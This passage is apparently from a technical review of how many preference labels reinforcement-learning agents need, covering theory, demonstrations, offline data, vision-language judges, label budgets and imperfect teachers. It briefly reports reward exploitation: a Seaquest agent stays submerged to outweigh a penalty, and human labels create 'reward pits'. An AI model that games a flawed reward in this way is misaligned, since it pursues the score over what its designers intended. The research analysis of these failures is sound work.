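Pavlovic and colleagues prove that the average shortfall goes to zero as the number of labels K grows, for every kernel in a widely used family, the Matérn kernels. Its rate is K raised to the power

−(b − 1)² / (2·b·(b + 1))

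With one input and ν = 2.5, b is 6 and the exponent is about −0.3, so halving the guaranteed shortfall takes about ten times as many labels. Walker has 30 inputs, counting both states and torques. At the same smoothness, b is 1.17 and the exponent is −0.0055, so halving the shortfall would take about 10⁵⁵ times as many labels. It is an open question whether a better algorithm could improve the rate. The theorem shows that learning from one bit per round is possible in this setting, but it gives no useful label count for a robot.

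*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) bounds only how far the final policy falls short of the best one, called simple regret. This suits training in simulation, where failures during training do little harm. The paper's algorithm, PSPL, uses an existing set of labeled pairs to form a probability distribution over rewards and dynamics. In each round it draws two samples from that distribution, computes the best policy for each, runs both, and asks the teacher which trajectory was better. The two policies differ wherever the agent is still unsure.

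The starting labels may come from an imperfect rater. As in *B-Pref*, β sets the rater's consistency, while λ describes how well the rater knows the true goal. If λ is 10, each of the rater's weights is typically off by 0.1. Asking the same rater again averages out the random errors that β describes, but doesn't correct a mistaken idea of the goal.

For S states, A actions and K further labels, the simple regret is at most on the order of

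√(δ₂·S²·A·H³ / K)

leaving out constants, logarithms and a smaller term. Here δ₂ is the probability that a policy built from the starting labels alone misses the target accuracy. If better starting data lower δ₂ from 0.5 to 0.05, the agent needs only a tenth as many new labels for the same guarantee. The bound assumes a finite number of states and averages over the rewards that the prior distribution considers possible.

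### What fails for neural networks

The reward models in PEBBLE and its successors don't meet the theory's central assumption that reward is a weighted sum of known features. A network learns its features from the labels, so no fixed d describes it. Treating each of 10,000 weights as a feature would make d² 100 million, yet QPA taught Walker to walk fairly well with 100 labels. Choosing the features in advance also gives the learner much of the information it would otherwise need from labels. The ten-step lock needs only 20 features with a dense reward, one for each action at each step, but 1,024 with the sparse reward, one for each sequence.

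Kernel functions come closer to neural networks, but Pavlovic and colleagues' theorem requires the agent to know the kernel beforehand. They mention the neural tangent kernel, which describes how very wide networks learn but treats their features as nearly fixed during training. Wu and Sun extend their method beyond linear rewards using a complexity measure called the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest series of comparisons in which the earlier answers never determine the next one. Their examples of function classes with a small eluder dimension include linear and kernel functions, but not deep networks.

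The counting argument needs none of these assumptions. A hundred binary answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰⁰ reward functions, however the agent represents them. A network that learns to walk from 100 labels has to rely on its own tendency to generalize for what the labels don't determine, and no theorem here explains why it so often generalizes well.

The Bradley-Terry teacher also simplifies human behavior, since people decline to answer close pairs and their errors can be systematic. Even with a scripted teacher that fits the model exactly, the bounds are useless on Walker, because the total reward over a 50-step segment can reach 50, which makes κ about 5 × 10²¹. Most published label counts come from the ideal teacher, which is the limit in which κ becomes infinite. The bounds therefore don't cover it, although its answers are the most informative.

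Finally, the theorems assume that the agent can reach every part of the environment that matters. REGIME needs an exploration method that learns the dynamics accurately under every policy it might choose, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues need a reinforcement learning method that always finds a nearly optimal policy for a given reward. In their pole-balancing test, they use a standard algorithm without that guarantee. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), which studies a teacher with four possible answers, places conditions on the compared trajectories that play the same role. Researchers have proved that exploration can meet such requirements in small environments with a finite number of states. But a coarsely divided Walker has 10²⁴ states, so the |S|² in REGIME's trajectory count becomes 10⁴⁸, which is too many possibilities for a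 robot to explore even if only comparisons count toward its budget.

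## Adding prior knowledge back

An agent doesn't have to explore from scratch if someone supplies outside knowledge, such as recordings of an expert, data from earlier robots or a model trained on images and text. Comparing agents with and without each kind of knowledge shows how many more labels an agent needs without it.

Prior knowledge can be about how to act or about what the teacher wants. Suppose Walker can already perform eight gaits, and the teacher wants one of them. Seven comparisons by an ideal teacher are enough to find it, because each eliminates one gait, and Walker needs no further practice. In this case, Walker has a behavioral prior, as a pretrained language model does for text. Now suppose Walker starts with random torques, but its reward model has learned from an earlier task to score posture and forward speed correctly. With this reward prior, Walker may need no labels,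 but it still has to practice for many thousands of steps before it can balance.

### Demonstrations in nine Atari games

Preference labels carry little information for the time they take. Ibarz and colleagues put the rate at a few hundred bits per hour of a person's work. They therefore added recordings of an expert game tester, three to nine episodes per game, which enter the training loop in three places:

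1. Before the teacher answers anything, the agent learns to imitate the expert.
2. The imitating agent plays the game, and its clips supply the first queries, so the teacher compares real attempts at the game.
3. The recordings stay in the replay buffer permanently. The agent keeps imitating them while it trains on the learned reward.

The imitation loss trains the critic to value the expert's action at least 1 higher than any other action. If the expert jumped, and the critic values jumping at 5 and standing still at 5.4, the loss is 5.4 + 1 − 5, or 1.4. The loss reaches zero once jumping is valued at least 1 higher.

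The researchers compared budgets of 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels, with three runs of 50 million steps per setting. A scripted teacher that followed the game's score gave most of the labels. The researchers chose Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because exploration is hard in these games. With labels alone, the agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and extra labels didn't help in Hero. With demonstrations, agents improved greatly in all three games and in Q*bert. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement.

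In Montezuma's Revenge, the recorded demonstrations amount to about 20 minutes of play, while 6,800 labels take about nine hours at the researchers' rate of 750 per hour. In Q*bert, agents with demonstrations and 1,133 labels outperformed agents with 6,800 labels alone. Recording the 84 minutes of Q*bert play and providing the 1,133 labels takes a person about three hours, compared with about nine for the 6,800 labels. Across all the games, Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach the same performance.

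Demonstrations can also produce labels directly. In some runs, the program paired each clip from the first queries with a random clip from the expert and marked the expert's clip as better. With 500 initial queries, this yields 1,000 extra labels without taking any of the teacher's time. These labels helped most in the three exploration games, where scores change rarely and the scripted teacher calls many pairs a tie. The automatic labels mark the expert's clip as better even when neither clip scores a point.

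The table shows scores with 6,800 labels. The last two columns both include demonstrations, and the agents in the third also had automatic labels.

| Game | Expert's average | Labels only | Labels and demonstrations | True reward and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
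| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Even with demonstrations, the agent in Montezuma's Revenge reached only 9% of the expert's score. In Private Eye, training on labels without the automatic ones made the agent much worse than pure imitation. In Seaquest, the agent never learned to bring its submarine to the surface. The researchers had replaced the end of each game with a small penalty, which the agent could outweigh by staying under water and shooting for longer. Labels also don't show how much better one clip is than another, so the agent had little reason to surface with rescued divers.

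Human labels were not a substitute for demonstrations. The contractors who labeled clips tended to prefer those in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction. Their labels created "reward pits" that trapped the agent in repetitive behavior instead of encouraging exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors also marked down deaths, which the game's score ignores, and the agent became passive. Christiano and colleagues had found that human judgments of progress helped in Enduro, so the benefit of such judgments seems to depend on the game.

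### Ten labels on recorded data

An agent may also have access to a large set of old recordings without rewards. *OPRIDE* selects pairs from such a set, asks the teacher about them, and trains a policy without collecting new experience. Because the recordings already contain the behavior, the labels only have to indicate which parts of it are good.

OPRIDE trains two reward models on the labels so far, and a value network for each. It then looks for the pair of clips, A and B, with the largest value of

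|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|

Suppose the first network gives clip A a value of 50 and clip B a value of 30, while the second gives them 20 and 40. The networks' values differ by 30 for A and −10 for B, so the score is |30 − (−10)| = 40. This is the gap between their estimates of how much better A is than B. If both networks rate A 20 points above B, the score is zero. If both networks give both clips low values, as with two ways of falling, the score is low.

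With ten labels per task, OPRIDE averages 67 on the ten robot-arm tasks of the paper's main comparison, on a normalized scale where 100 corresponds to an expert. (The paper gives the average as 65.3, but its ten scores average 67.3.) The best earlier method averages 57, and a method that chooses pairs by disagreement between reward models averages 30. Choosing pairs by differences in value instead of reward raised the score from 18 to 79 on Sweep, but only from 87 to 88 on Reach.

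Ten labels are not always enough to reach the plateau. Performance on the hammer task rises from 50 with 10 labels to 76 with 20 and 80 with 100. When the arm pushes a coffee cup, performance is already 57 with 10 labels and rises only to 60 with 100.

The recordings were also far from random. All 1,000 for each task were made using a controller hand-written for that task, with some noise added to its actions. In 950 of them, a random action replaced the controller's 80% of the time, so one step in five still came from the controller. The other 50 had no such replacement and show whole attempts. Writing these controllers required someone to know how to do each task before the teacher gave the first label.

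This knowledge can account for much of the score. Offline algorithms avoid actions that are missing from the data, so they can do well even if the reward is wrong. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that a trivial reward function gives good policies on many standard offline datasets, which makes these datasets unsuitable for testing learned rewards. The OPRIDE paper includes this check. The same offline algorithm trained on a reward of zero everywhere, on random rewards and on the true reward with its sign reversed:

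| Task | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward | OPRIDE, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 59.1 |
| Push Wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 45.4 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 50.3 |
| Coffee Push | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 59.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 78.5 |

On Push, ten labels add less than two points to what the agent achieves with no reward information. On Soccer, they do barely better than a reward that penalizes success. But the labels clearly matter on Coffee Push and Sweep, so the claim that about ten labels can be enough holds for some tasks, given recordings of this quality.

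A test with people used more labels. Fifteen people with gaming experience each compared 50 pairs per Atari game, or 750 pairs per game in total. In Breakout, OPRIDE scored 257 and the best earlier method scored 154.

### Learning the environment before the task

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* tests recordings of agents that sought novelty in simulated environments without pursuing any task, so the recordings contain no expert behavior. The paper's method, FB-PbRL, first uses them to learn general knowledge about where actions lead.

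This knowledge is a successor measure, which counts how often the agent will visit each state in the future, with later visits counting for less. Suppose that after getting up from a crouch, Walker would spend a discounted 80 steps standing and 20 lying down. If the reward is 0.7 per step for standing and −0.4 for lying down, the value of getting up is 80 × 0.7 − 20 × 0.4, or 48. If the teacher wants Walker to lie down instead, the rewards change but the counts for this behavior stay the same. An agent that knows the counts for many behaviors can therefore evaluate them for any reward.

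Storing a count for every pair of states is impossible for a robot, so two networks compress them. A forward network F describes where an action leads, and a backward network B describes each state by a vector b. A task is a vector z of a few hundred numbers, and the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · z

During pretraining, a single policy learns to act for many different values of z, so labels are then needed only to find the right z. FB-PbRL averages the vectors b over each clip and uses the Bradley-Terry formula with z · b in place of the summed reward.

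If the first number in b measured forward movement and the second measured height, a z of (1, 0) would describe a teacher who cares only about moving forward. Each answer shifts z toward the preferred clip's vector and away from the other's. When the networks are frozen, the loss is convex in z, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. A second version of the method also fine-tunes the networks on the labels.

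A scripted teacher supplied 2,000 labels per task, marking close pairs as ties. The table compares true returns, averaged over four tasks per environment, with those of the best of five earlier methods that learned from the same recordings.

| Environment | Best earlier method | Searching for z only | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
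| Point mass | 338 | 69 | 571 |

Reducing the labels from 2,000 to 200 lowered the return on Quadruped by only about 10%, to about 740 over its four tasks. The agent learned from recordings that anyone could collect without knowing the task. QPA, which starts without recordings, reached 670 on Quadruped's walking task with 1,000 labels. The comparison is rough, since the teachers and the sets of tasks differ, but it suggests that prior knowledge of the environment can reduce the number of labels needed even when no one has shown the agent what to do.

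The method still depends on what the recordings contain. In the point-mass environment, an agent has to move to one of four corners, and it scored 6 out of 1,000 when the target was the bottom right corner. Some regions rarely appear in the recordings, and short clips provided little information about them. In a related test, the unmodified forward-backward method scored 236 for that corner even with access to the true rewards, so better labels alone would probably not have solved the problem.

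### A cheap judge for the easy pairs

A model pretrained on images and text can supply knowledge of what the teacher wants. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language embedding model, which turns images and sentences into vectors that point in similar directions when the sentence describes the image. For a task such as "open the door", the similarity between the sentence and each camera image serves as a rough reward.

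Their method, ROVED, adds this judge to PEBBLE. Every 3,000 steps it draws 128 pairs of segments from the replay buffer, and the embedding model picks a winner for each. ROVED then compares this choice with the prediction of the reward model. If the reward model gives the chosen winner a probability p, the mismatch is −log p:

- With p = 0.9, the mismatch is 0.11. ROVED accepts the label and trains on it.
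- With p = 0.0005, the mismatch is 7.6, which is above the upper threshold of 6.9. ROVED assumes that the embedding model is wrong and reverses the label.
- With p = 0.02, the mismatch is 3.9. If this is also above the lower threshold, which changes during training, the pair becomes a candidate for the teacher.

The teacher labels at most 32 of the uncertain pairs per session. These labels train the reward model and two small networks on top of the embedding model, which stays frozen. The small networks also learn to predict which action led from one image to the next, so that they adapt as the agent's behavior changes.

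On most of the eight robot-arm tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many teacher labels. The saving was 63.5% on Button Press, 66.6% on Sweep Into and 80% on Drawer Open. Agents trained only on the embedding model's reward failed to achieve meaningful success. ROVED still did reasonably well when it sent randomly chosen pairs to the teacher, so part of the saving comes from the extra labels from the embedding model.

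Ghosh and colleagues set the budgets at the smallest number of labels with which PEBBLE succeeded more than 50% of the time. That is a fairly low success rate, and the savings could be different for an agent that has to succeed almost always. ROVED also cannot catch a mistake that both judges make, because it accepts their shared answer without asking the teacher.

The easy labels are still useful when a large vision-language model replaces the human teacher. Gemini 1.5 Pro took about five seconds per query, no faster than the people in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, while ROVED's own labels took under 0.009 seconds. With Gemini as the teacher, ROVED needed half as many queries as the earlier method that used Gemini for every label.

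### Reward models from earlier tasks

Many robot tasks resemble one another, so labels from old tasks can help with new ones. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, pretrain a reward model on comparisons from ten robot-arm tasks. They use a meta-learning method, MAML, which searches for starting weights that adapt quickly. For each old task i, it takes a trial step from the starting weights ψ:

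ψᵢ = ψ − α · (gradient of the loss on task i's labels)

It then updates ψ to reduce the total loss across all ten tasks after these trial steps. Ordinary pretraining would instead fit ψ itself to the old tasks.

On a new task, the method resets the reward model to ψ after every labeling session and adapts it again to all the labels collected so far. A version that started from ψ but continued training without resetting did better than PEBBLE but worse than the full method. Resetting gives early and late labels the same influence, as in PoLiCER.

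The agent's policy starts without any of this knowledge. Hejna and Sadigh also replace PEBBLE's unsupervised exploration with the pretrained reward model, so the experiment tests a reward prior almost in isolation. On six new tasks with a scripted teacher, the method matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward in all but Button Press. It used one-twentieth of PEBBLE's largest label budgets, which reached 50,000, so it still used up to 2,500 labels.

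The factor of 20 probably overstates the saving. Hejna and Sadigh say PEBBLE needs 25,000 labels to learn to open a drawer, but in the RUNE experiments PEBBLE succeeded 94% of the time on that task with 5,000. The count also excludes the labels for the ten old tasks. A program produced them from known rewards, but a person would have to supply them if the old tasks had no reward function.

ROVED's adapted networks can transfer in the same way. Networks adapted on door opening helped an agent learn to open a drawer, and networks adapted on window closing helped with window opening. On the new tasks, ROVED needed 75% to 90% fewer labels than PEBBLE, in the best case 2,500 instead of 25,000. The first task still needs its own labels, so the method saves the most when there are many related tasks.

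*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) transfers behavior instead. Its method, ANOLE, trains a policy on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one, then uses comparisons of trajectories to identify the new task. It chooses informative queries and allows for wrong answers. Hejna and Sadigh expect adapting a policy to need more labels than adapting a reward model, because reinforcement learning is harder than fitting labels. But if the policy already covers the new task, the labels are only needed to identify it, as with Walker's eight gaits.

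### What a prior can cost

A behavioral prior can limit the agent to the skill level of whoever supplied it. In Enduro, where the expert played poorly, agents did worse with demonstrations than without them. The Breakout demonstrations never show the best strategy, tunneling behind the wall of bricks, and automatic labels that favored the expert hurt performance in that game.

Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the imitation loss during training. Scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed the expert's guidance. A designer would therefore have to know in advance whether the demonstrations are better than what the agent could find by itself. Imitation was also fragile. When the researchers accidentally hid the on-screen score slightly differently in the recordings than in the agent's own view, scores dropped to zero in the games that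 rely on demonstrations.

With recorded data, more labels cannot remove this limit. The *OPRIDE* paper bounds the gap between the final policy and the best one with the sum of two errors. The first shrinks with more recordings and depends on how well they cover good behavior. The second shrinks with the number of labels K, roughly as 1/√K. If both errors are 0.2 with ten labels, a thousand labels reduce the second to 0.02, but the bound only falls from 0.4 to 0.22.

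A reward prior doesn't restrict the agent's actions in this way, but it can send the agent toward the wrong goal. When Ghosh and colleagues stopped updating the embedding model with the teacher's answers, success rose at first and then fell as the model's outputs matched the task less and less. The teacher then has to use labels to correct the prior, and the agent may already have learned the wrong behavior.

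## Label budgets in simulated control

An agent without demonstrations, recordings or a reward model from an earlier task has to learn from its own practice and the teacher's labels. The table lists published label budgets for such agents. "Scripted" means an ideal scripted teacher, and the last column compares each result with that of the same kind of agent trained on the true reward.

| Method | Year | Task | Labels | Teacher | Result against the true reward |
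|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 design | 2017 | Eight robot tasks | 700 | Scripted | Nearly matches |
| 2017 design | 2017 | Eight robot tasks | 1,400 | Scripted | Slightly better |
| 2017 design | 2017 | Pong and BeamRider | 3,300 | Scripted | Matches or comes close |
| 2017 design | 2017 | Seven Atari games | 5,500 | Contractors | Mixed: better on Enduro, stuck on Qbert's first level |
| 2017 design | 2017 | Backflip | 900 | The researchers | No true reward to compare |
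| Preference PPO | 2021 | Walker, Cheetah, Quadruped | 1,400 or 2,100 | Scripted | Falls short |
| PEBBLE | 2021 | Walker, Cheetah, Quadruped | 1,400 | Scripted | Matches |
| PEBBLE | 2021 | Six robot-arm tasks | 2,500 to 50,000 | Scripted | Matches |
| SURF | 2022 | Window Open | 400 | Scripted | Matches |
| QPA | 2023 | Walker, walking | 100 | Scripted | 85% of the return |
| QPA | 2023 | Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | Scripted | 93% of the return |
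| SENIOR with MRN | 2025 | Six robot-arm tasks | 250 or 1,000 | Scripted | 97% average success, no average for the true reward |
| UBP2 | 2026 | Ten robot-arm tasks | 500 to 10,000 | Scripted | 76% success averaged over training, no comparison |

The label budgets for locomotion fall from 700 to 100 in six years, but the rows aren't directly comparable because the simulators, clip lengths and standards of success differ. A published budget is also the number of labels the researchers allowed, and they seldom search for the smallest number that works.

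### The counts from 2017

Christiano and colleagues used eight robot tasks, from balancing a pendulum to walking on four legs. They removed the usual penalty for large torques because a person watching a video can't see torques. With 700 scripted labels, training on the learned reward was less stable than training on the true reward but reached about the same average performance. With 1,400 labels, it performed slightly better than training on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also credits behavior that usually precedes high reward.

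The Atari games were harder. Agents trained on scripted labels learned Seaquest and Qbert more slowly than with ordinary reinforcement learning but eventually came near its level, which they never did on Space Invaders or Breakout. On most games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 scripted ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels may have done worse because of labeling errors, disagreement between contractors who worked on the same run, or contractors' uneven pace, which can concentrate labels on a narrow range of behavior.

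They also estimated that about 5,000 comparisons take five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of computing for one Atari run cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would soon bring little benefit. That holds for tasks of this size, but the largest budget in the table, PEBBLE's 50,000 labels, would take one person about 56 hours at four seconds each.

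### PEBBLE and its on-policy rival

In the PEBBLE experiments, Lee and colleagues compared each method with a ceiling, the score its underlying reinforcement learning algorithm reaches when trained on the true reward. That algorithm is soft actor-critic for PEBBLE and PPO, which is on-policy, for Preference PPO. PPO might score lower than soft actor-critic even with a perfect reward, so comparing the two methods directly could make a weakness of the algorithm look like an effect of the labels.

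Over ten runs per task, PEBBLE reached its ceiling on Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped with 1,400 labels. Preference PPO did not reach its own ceiling with either 1,400 or 2,100 labels. Lee and colleagues also ran PEBBLE with 400 and 700 labels, but they claim a match only at 1,400.

On the robot arm, PEBBLE matched its ceiling on all six tasks, but with much larger budgets. These were 2,500 to 10,000 labels for closing a drawer, opening a window, opening a door and pressing a button, and 25,000 or 50,000 for opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. Judging by PEBBLE's later results in the RUNE experiments, the drawer-opening budget was probably far larger than necessary.

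### Labels of different sizes

A label on a long clip covers more behavior than a label on a short one. PEBBLE's robot-arm clips were 10 steps long, and those in the SENIOR experiments were 50. Each label compares two clips, so on Window Open, PEBBLE's smallest budget of 2,500 labels covered 50,000 steps of movement (2,500 × 2 × 10), and SENIOR's 250 labels covered 25,000 (250 × 2 × 50). SENIOR used a tenth as many labels as PEBBLE, but its teacher judged half as much behavior.

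Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, and that raters needed more time to judge them. Human rating time would therefore be a fairer unit than the number of labels, but most papers use a scripted teacher and so have no rating time to report.

Several later papers use PEBBLE as the baseline, and its results vary widely between them. Ni and colleagues ran it in the SENIOR experiments, and the RUNE and QPA experiments include two of the same tasks. All three papers used an ideal scripted teacher and five runs.

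| Task | Labels | PEBBLE's success rate | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | 1,000 | 60% | SENIOR |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 90% | RUNE |
| Door Open | 3,000 | 80% | QPA |
| Door Open | 4,000 | 100% | RUNE |
| Door Unlock | 1,000 | 52% | SENIOR |
| Door Unlock | 2,000 | 74% | QPA |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 64% | RUNE |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 66% | RUNE |

More labels help on Door Open overall, but PEBBLE did better with 2,000 labels in one set of experiments than with 3,000 in another. On Door Unlock, results were better with 2,000 labels in the QPA experiments than with 5,000 in the RUNE experiments. With five runs, one failed run changes the average by 20 points, so a claim that a method halves the number of labels is hard to check against results from a different paper.

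### Teachers with human faults

Nearly every row in the main table comes from a teacher that never errs. For *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues wrote a program that can imitate several human faults. It first gives each clip a weighted total of its true rewards:

S = r_H + γ·r_(H−1) + γ²·r_(H−2) + …

Here r_H is the reward at the clip's last step, and γ is a discount factor that can make earlier steps count for less. The program multiplies these totals by the rationality constant β and puts them into the Bradley-Terry formula.

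The benchmark changes one setting at a time:

| Teacher | Setting | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | β without limit, γ = 1 | Always picks the clip with the higher total |
| Noisy | β = 1 | Errs most often when the totals are close |
| Mistaken | 10% error rate | Reverses the right answer in one query out of ten |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | Judges a clip mostly by its ending |
| Skipping | Threshold | Declines to answer if both clips have low totals |
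| Tie-calling | Threshold | Calls a tie if the totals are close |

Suppose Walker strides well in clip A for 40 steps, earning a reward of 0.8 per step, and then stumbles for 10 steps at 0.1. In clip B it shuffles for 50 steps at 0.5. The ideal teacher gives A a total of 33 and B a total of 25, and prefers A. The short-sighted teacher puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten steps, so it gives A about 3.4 and B about 5.0, and prefers B.

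The skipping teacher uses the tie-calling teacher's threshold, so it skips a pair only if both clips earn less than a tenth of the agent's usual reward at that point in training. A real person might show several of these faults at once, and Lee and colleagues note that the program can combine them.

### The normalized return

To compare tasks with different scales, *B-Pref* divides the agent's score by the score of an agent trained on the true reward:

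normalized return = average return with preferences / average return with the true reward

A value of 1 means that the agent lost nothing by learning from labels. For the robot arm, the success rate replaces the return.

Normalized return isolates the performance lost by not knowing the reward, which labels should help recover. But it can make an agent look better than it is when the true-reward agent is weak. In the QPA experiments, the Humanoid agent with 10,000 labels scored 467 and the true-reward agent scored 503, a normalized return of 0.93. The Walker agent with 100 labels scored 803 against 949, or 0.85. Humanoid has the higher normalized return, although its agent earned less than half of the 1,000 available points and Walker's earned about 80%.

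### One wrong answer in ten

Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE and Preference PPO with all six teachers on Walker, Quadruped and two robot-arm tasks. They allowed up to 2,000 labels for locomotion and 20,000 for the robot arm. Both methods did fairly well with the ideal, skipping and tie-calling teachers, whose answers are never wrong, but often did poorly with the mistaken and noisy teachers. The paper charts the drop but gives no single figure for it.

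The lost information can explain only part of such a drop. In the earlier case of two equally likely rewards that rank a pair in opposite orders, an answer from an error-free teacher provides 1 bit. If the teacher reverses 10% of its answers, each answer provides 1 − H(0.1), or 0.53 bits, so a learner that knew the error rate and used it perfectly would need about twice as many labels.

The usual loss does not account for such errors. Suppose a reward model is trained on 500 labels, 50 of them wrong, and scores the truly better clip 5 higher in every pair. Each right label adds 0.007 to the loss and each wrong one adds 5.0, so the 50 wrong labels make up about 250 of a total loss of 253, even though the model ranks every pair correctly. Training will either shrink all the score differences or fit the reward to the wrong labels, and a network with three layers of 256 units can easily memorize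 50 labels.

Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing, an established remedy that replaces the label (1, 0) with (0.95, 0.05). On Walker with 500 labels and the mistaken teacher, it helped only marginally. STAR's margin softens labels in the same way and helped with an ideal teacher, where the problem was overconfidence. Softening limits how far a wrong label can move the reward, but the label still moves it in the wrong direction.

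Newer selection rules have the same weakness. Ni and colleagues reversed 10% of the answers on Door Lock and Handle Press, and report that success fell dramatically with both SENIOR's rule for choosing pairs and QPA. SENIOR picks pairs that look easy to compare, which should reduce a person's errors, but the test reversed answers on easy and hard pairs alike.

### People as teachers

The smallest budgets with human labels come from researchers who taught their own agents behaviors that have no standard reward:

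| Behavior | Year | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot, does backflips | 2017 | 900 |
| Cheetah runs on one leg | 2017 | 800 |
| Enduro car stays level with other cars | 2017 | About 1,300 |
| Cart swings a pole | 2021 | 50 |
| Quadruped waves a front leg | 2021 | 200 |
| Hopper does a backflip | 2021 | 50 |
| Walker walks on both legs | 2021 | 200 |

The three rows from 2017 come from Christiano and colleagues, who trained each of the two robots in under an hour. The four from 2021 come from PEBBLE, for which Lee and colleagues watched one-second clips and took at most an hour on each behavior. They could also control the agent precisely enough to teach variants of the same task, such as waving a different leg or spinning the other way.

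The backflip took 900 labels in 2017 and 50 in 2021. This is the most striking reduction in human labels on record, but it is weak evidence of an 18-fold gain in label efficiency, because the two groups used different learning algorithms and judged the results by watching videos instead of using a score. Both also had expert teachers. Someone who knows how the reward model learns can reward a half-turn early on and demand a clean landing later, and can tell when a batch of labels has gone wrong. At three to five seconds each, 50 labels take at most about four minutes, so most of the hour would have gone to waiting for the agent.

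The contractors in the 2017 experiments are a better test of ordinary teachers. They had never seen the tasks or the algorithm before, and received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and rules for breaking ties. For Atari, they first played the game for five minutes. For lack of time, an author provided the labels for two of the eight robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah. Each human-label curve is a single run, while the scripted curves average three or five, and one contractor's irregular schedule visibly disrupted the Hopper's progress.

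On most of the 2017 robot tasks, human labels were 50 to 100% as efficient as scripted ones. If the same held for PEBBLE, its 1,400 scripted labels would correspond to between 1,400 and 2,800 human labels, or roughly one and a half to three hours of work. This range may not carry over, because PEBBLE collects labels at different points in training and chooses queries by a different rule than the 2017 method did.

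Participants in the OPRIDE and DAPPER studies judged recorded play or robots that had already finished training, so neither study shows how many human labels an agent needs when it starts from random behavior.

### What the budgets leave out

A scripted teacher answers using a reward that somebody has already designed. In the eight robot tasks from 2017, the rewards depend so simply on distances, positions and velocities that Christiano and colleagues say they could have fitted them with a much smaller model. For the robot arm, Lee and colleagues used a newer version of the rewards because it made the tasks more stable. With rewards like these, the teacher can rank two failed attempts by how close the gripper came to the handle. If its reward depended only on whether the door had opened, it would call most early pairs a tie, and the budgets in the table would probably be far too small.

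The agents also receive precise joint angles and object positions, which a robot outside the simulator would have to estimate from sensors. The 2017 Atari agents learned from images and had several times as many labels as the robots, although the games differ from the robot tasks in many other ways. When Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on camera images, they first passed each image through DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on other data, so the agent had prior knowledge that isn't included in its label count.

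Tuning also uses labels, but reported label budgets leave them out. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues optimized every setting separately for each task. PEBBLE's learning rate is ten times higher on Cheetah than on Quadruped. Ni and colleagues tried three decay rates for SENIOR's exploration bonus and reported the best. Repeating that search with human labels would take 750 labels instead of 250 on a task such as Window Open, plus more to find out which of the three agents was best. In simulation, the experimenter can compare the agents by their success rates without using any labels.

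Nabail and colleagues chose UBP2's planning horizon separately for each task, and a poor choice can hurt performance. On Sweep Into, success averaged 36% with a horizon of 7 steps and 15% with a horizon of 11, while on Door Open the longer horizon worked better.

Practice is the largest requirement that label counts leave out. The 2017 Atari agents played for 50 million steps at 15 steps per second of game time, which is more than 38 days of continuous play for about five hours of human labeling. UBP2 adds imagined practice, because its planner simulates about 21,500 steps before each move. On Sweep Into, where it uses 5,000 labels over about 500,000 moves, this comes to roughly 11 billion imagined steps. This much computation is manageable in a simulator, but a physical robot can't practice for 38 days without wear, supervision and someone to reset the scene.

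Success in simulation also doesn't guarantee success on a physical robot. Ni and colleagues retrained all six methods in a simulation adjusted to match their laboratory, and each opened the door at least 95% of the time. When they moved the policies to a physical arm, only SENIOR with MRN succeeded more than 55% of the time, and QPA, which never failed in simulation, succeeded 30% of the time.

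## Label budgets in language-model RLHF

Published label budgets in simulated control run from 100 labels for a walking robot to 50,000 for a robot arm. Language models start with far more ability than either robot, yet their budgets run from 5,000 labels to more than a million. These larger budgets are not good evidence that a behavioral prior saves no labels, because the two kinds of training do different jobs. A control run usually teaches one behavior using error-free labels from a program, while a language-model run often has to improve the answers to many thousands of different requests using labels from people who frequently disagree.

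### What the model has before the first label

Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good responses. For the InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The contractors compared the model's own responses only after this fine-tuning. The demonstrations served roughly the same purpose as the expert's recordings did for the Atari agents.

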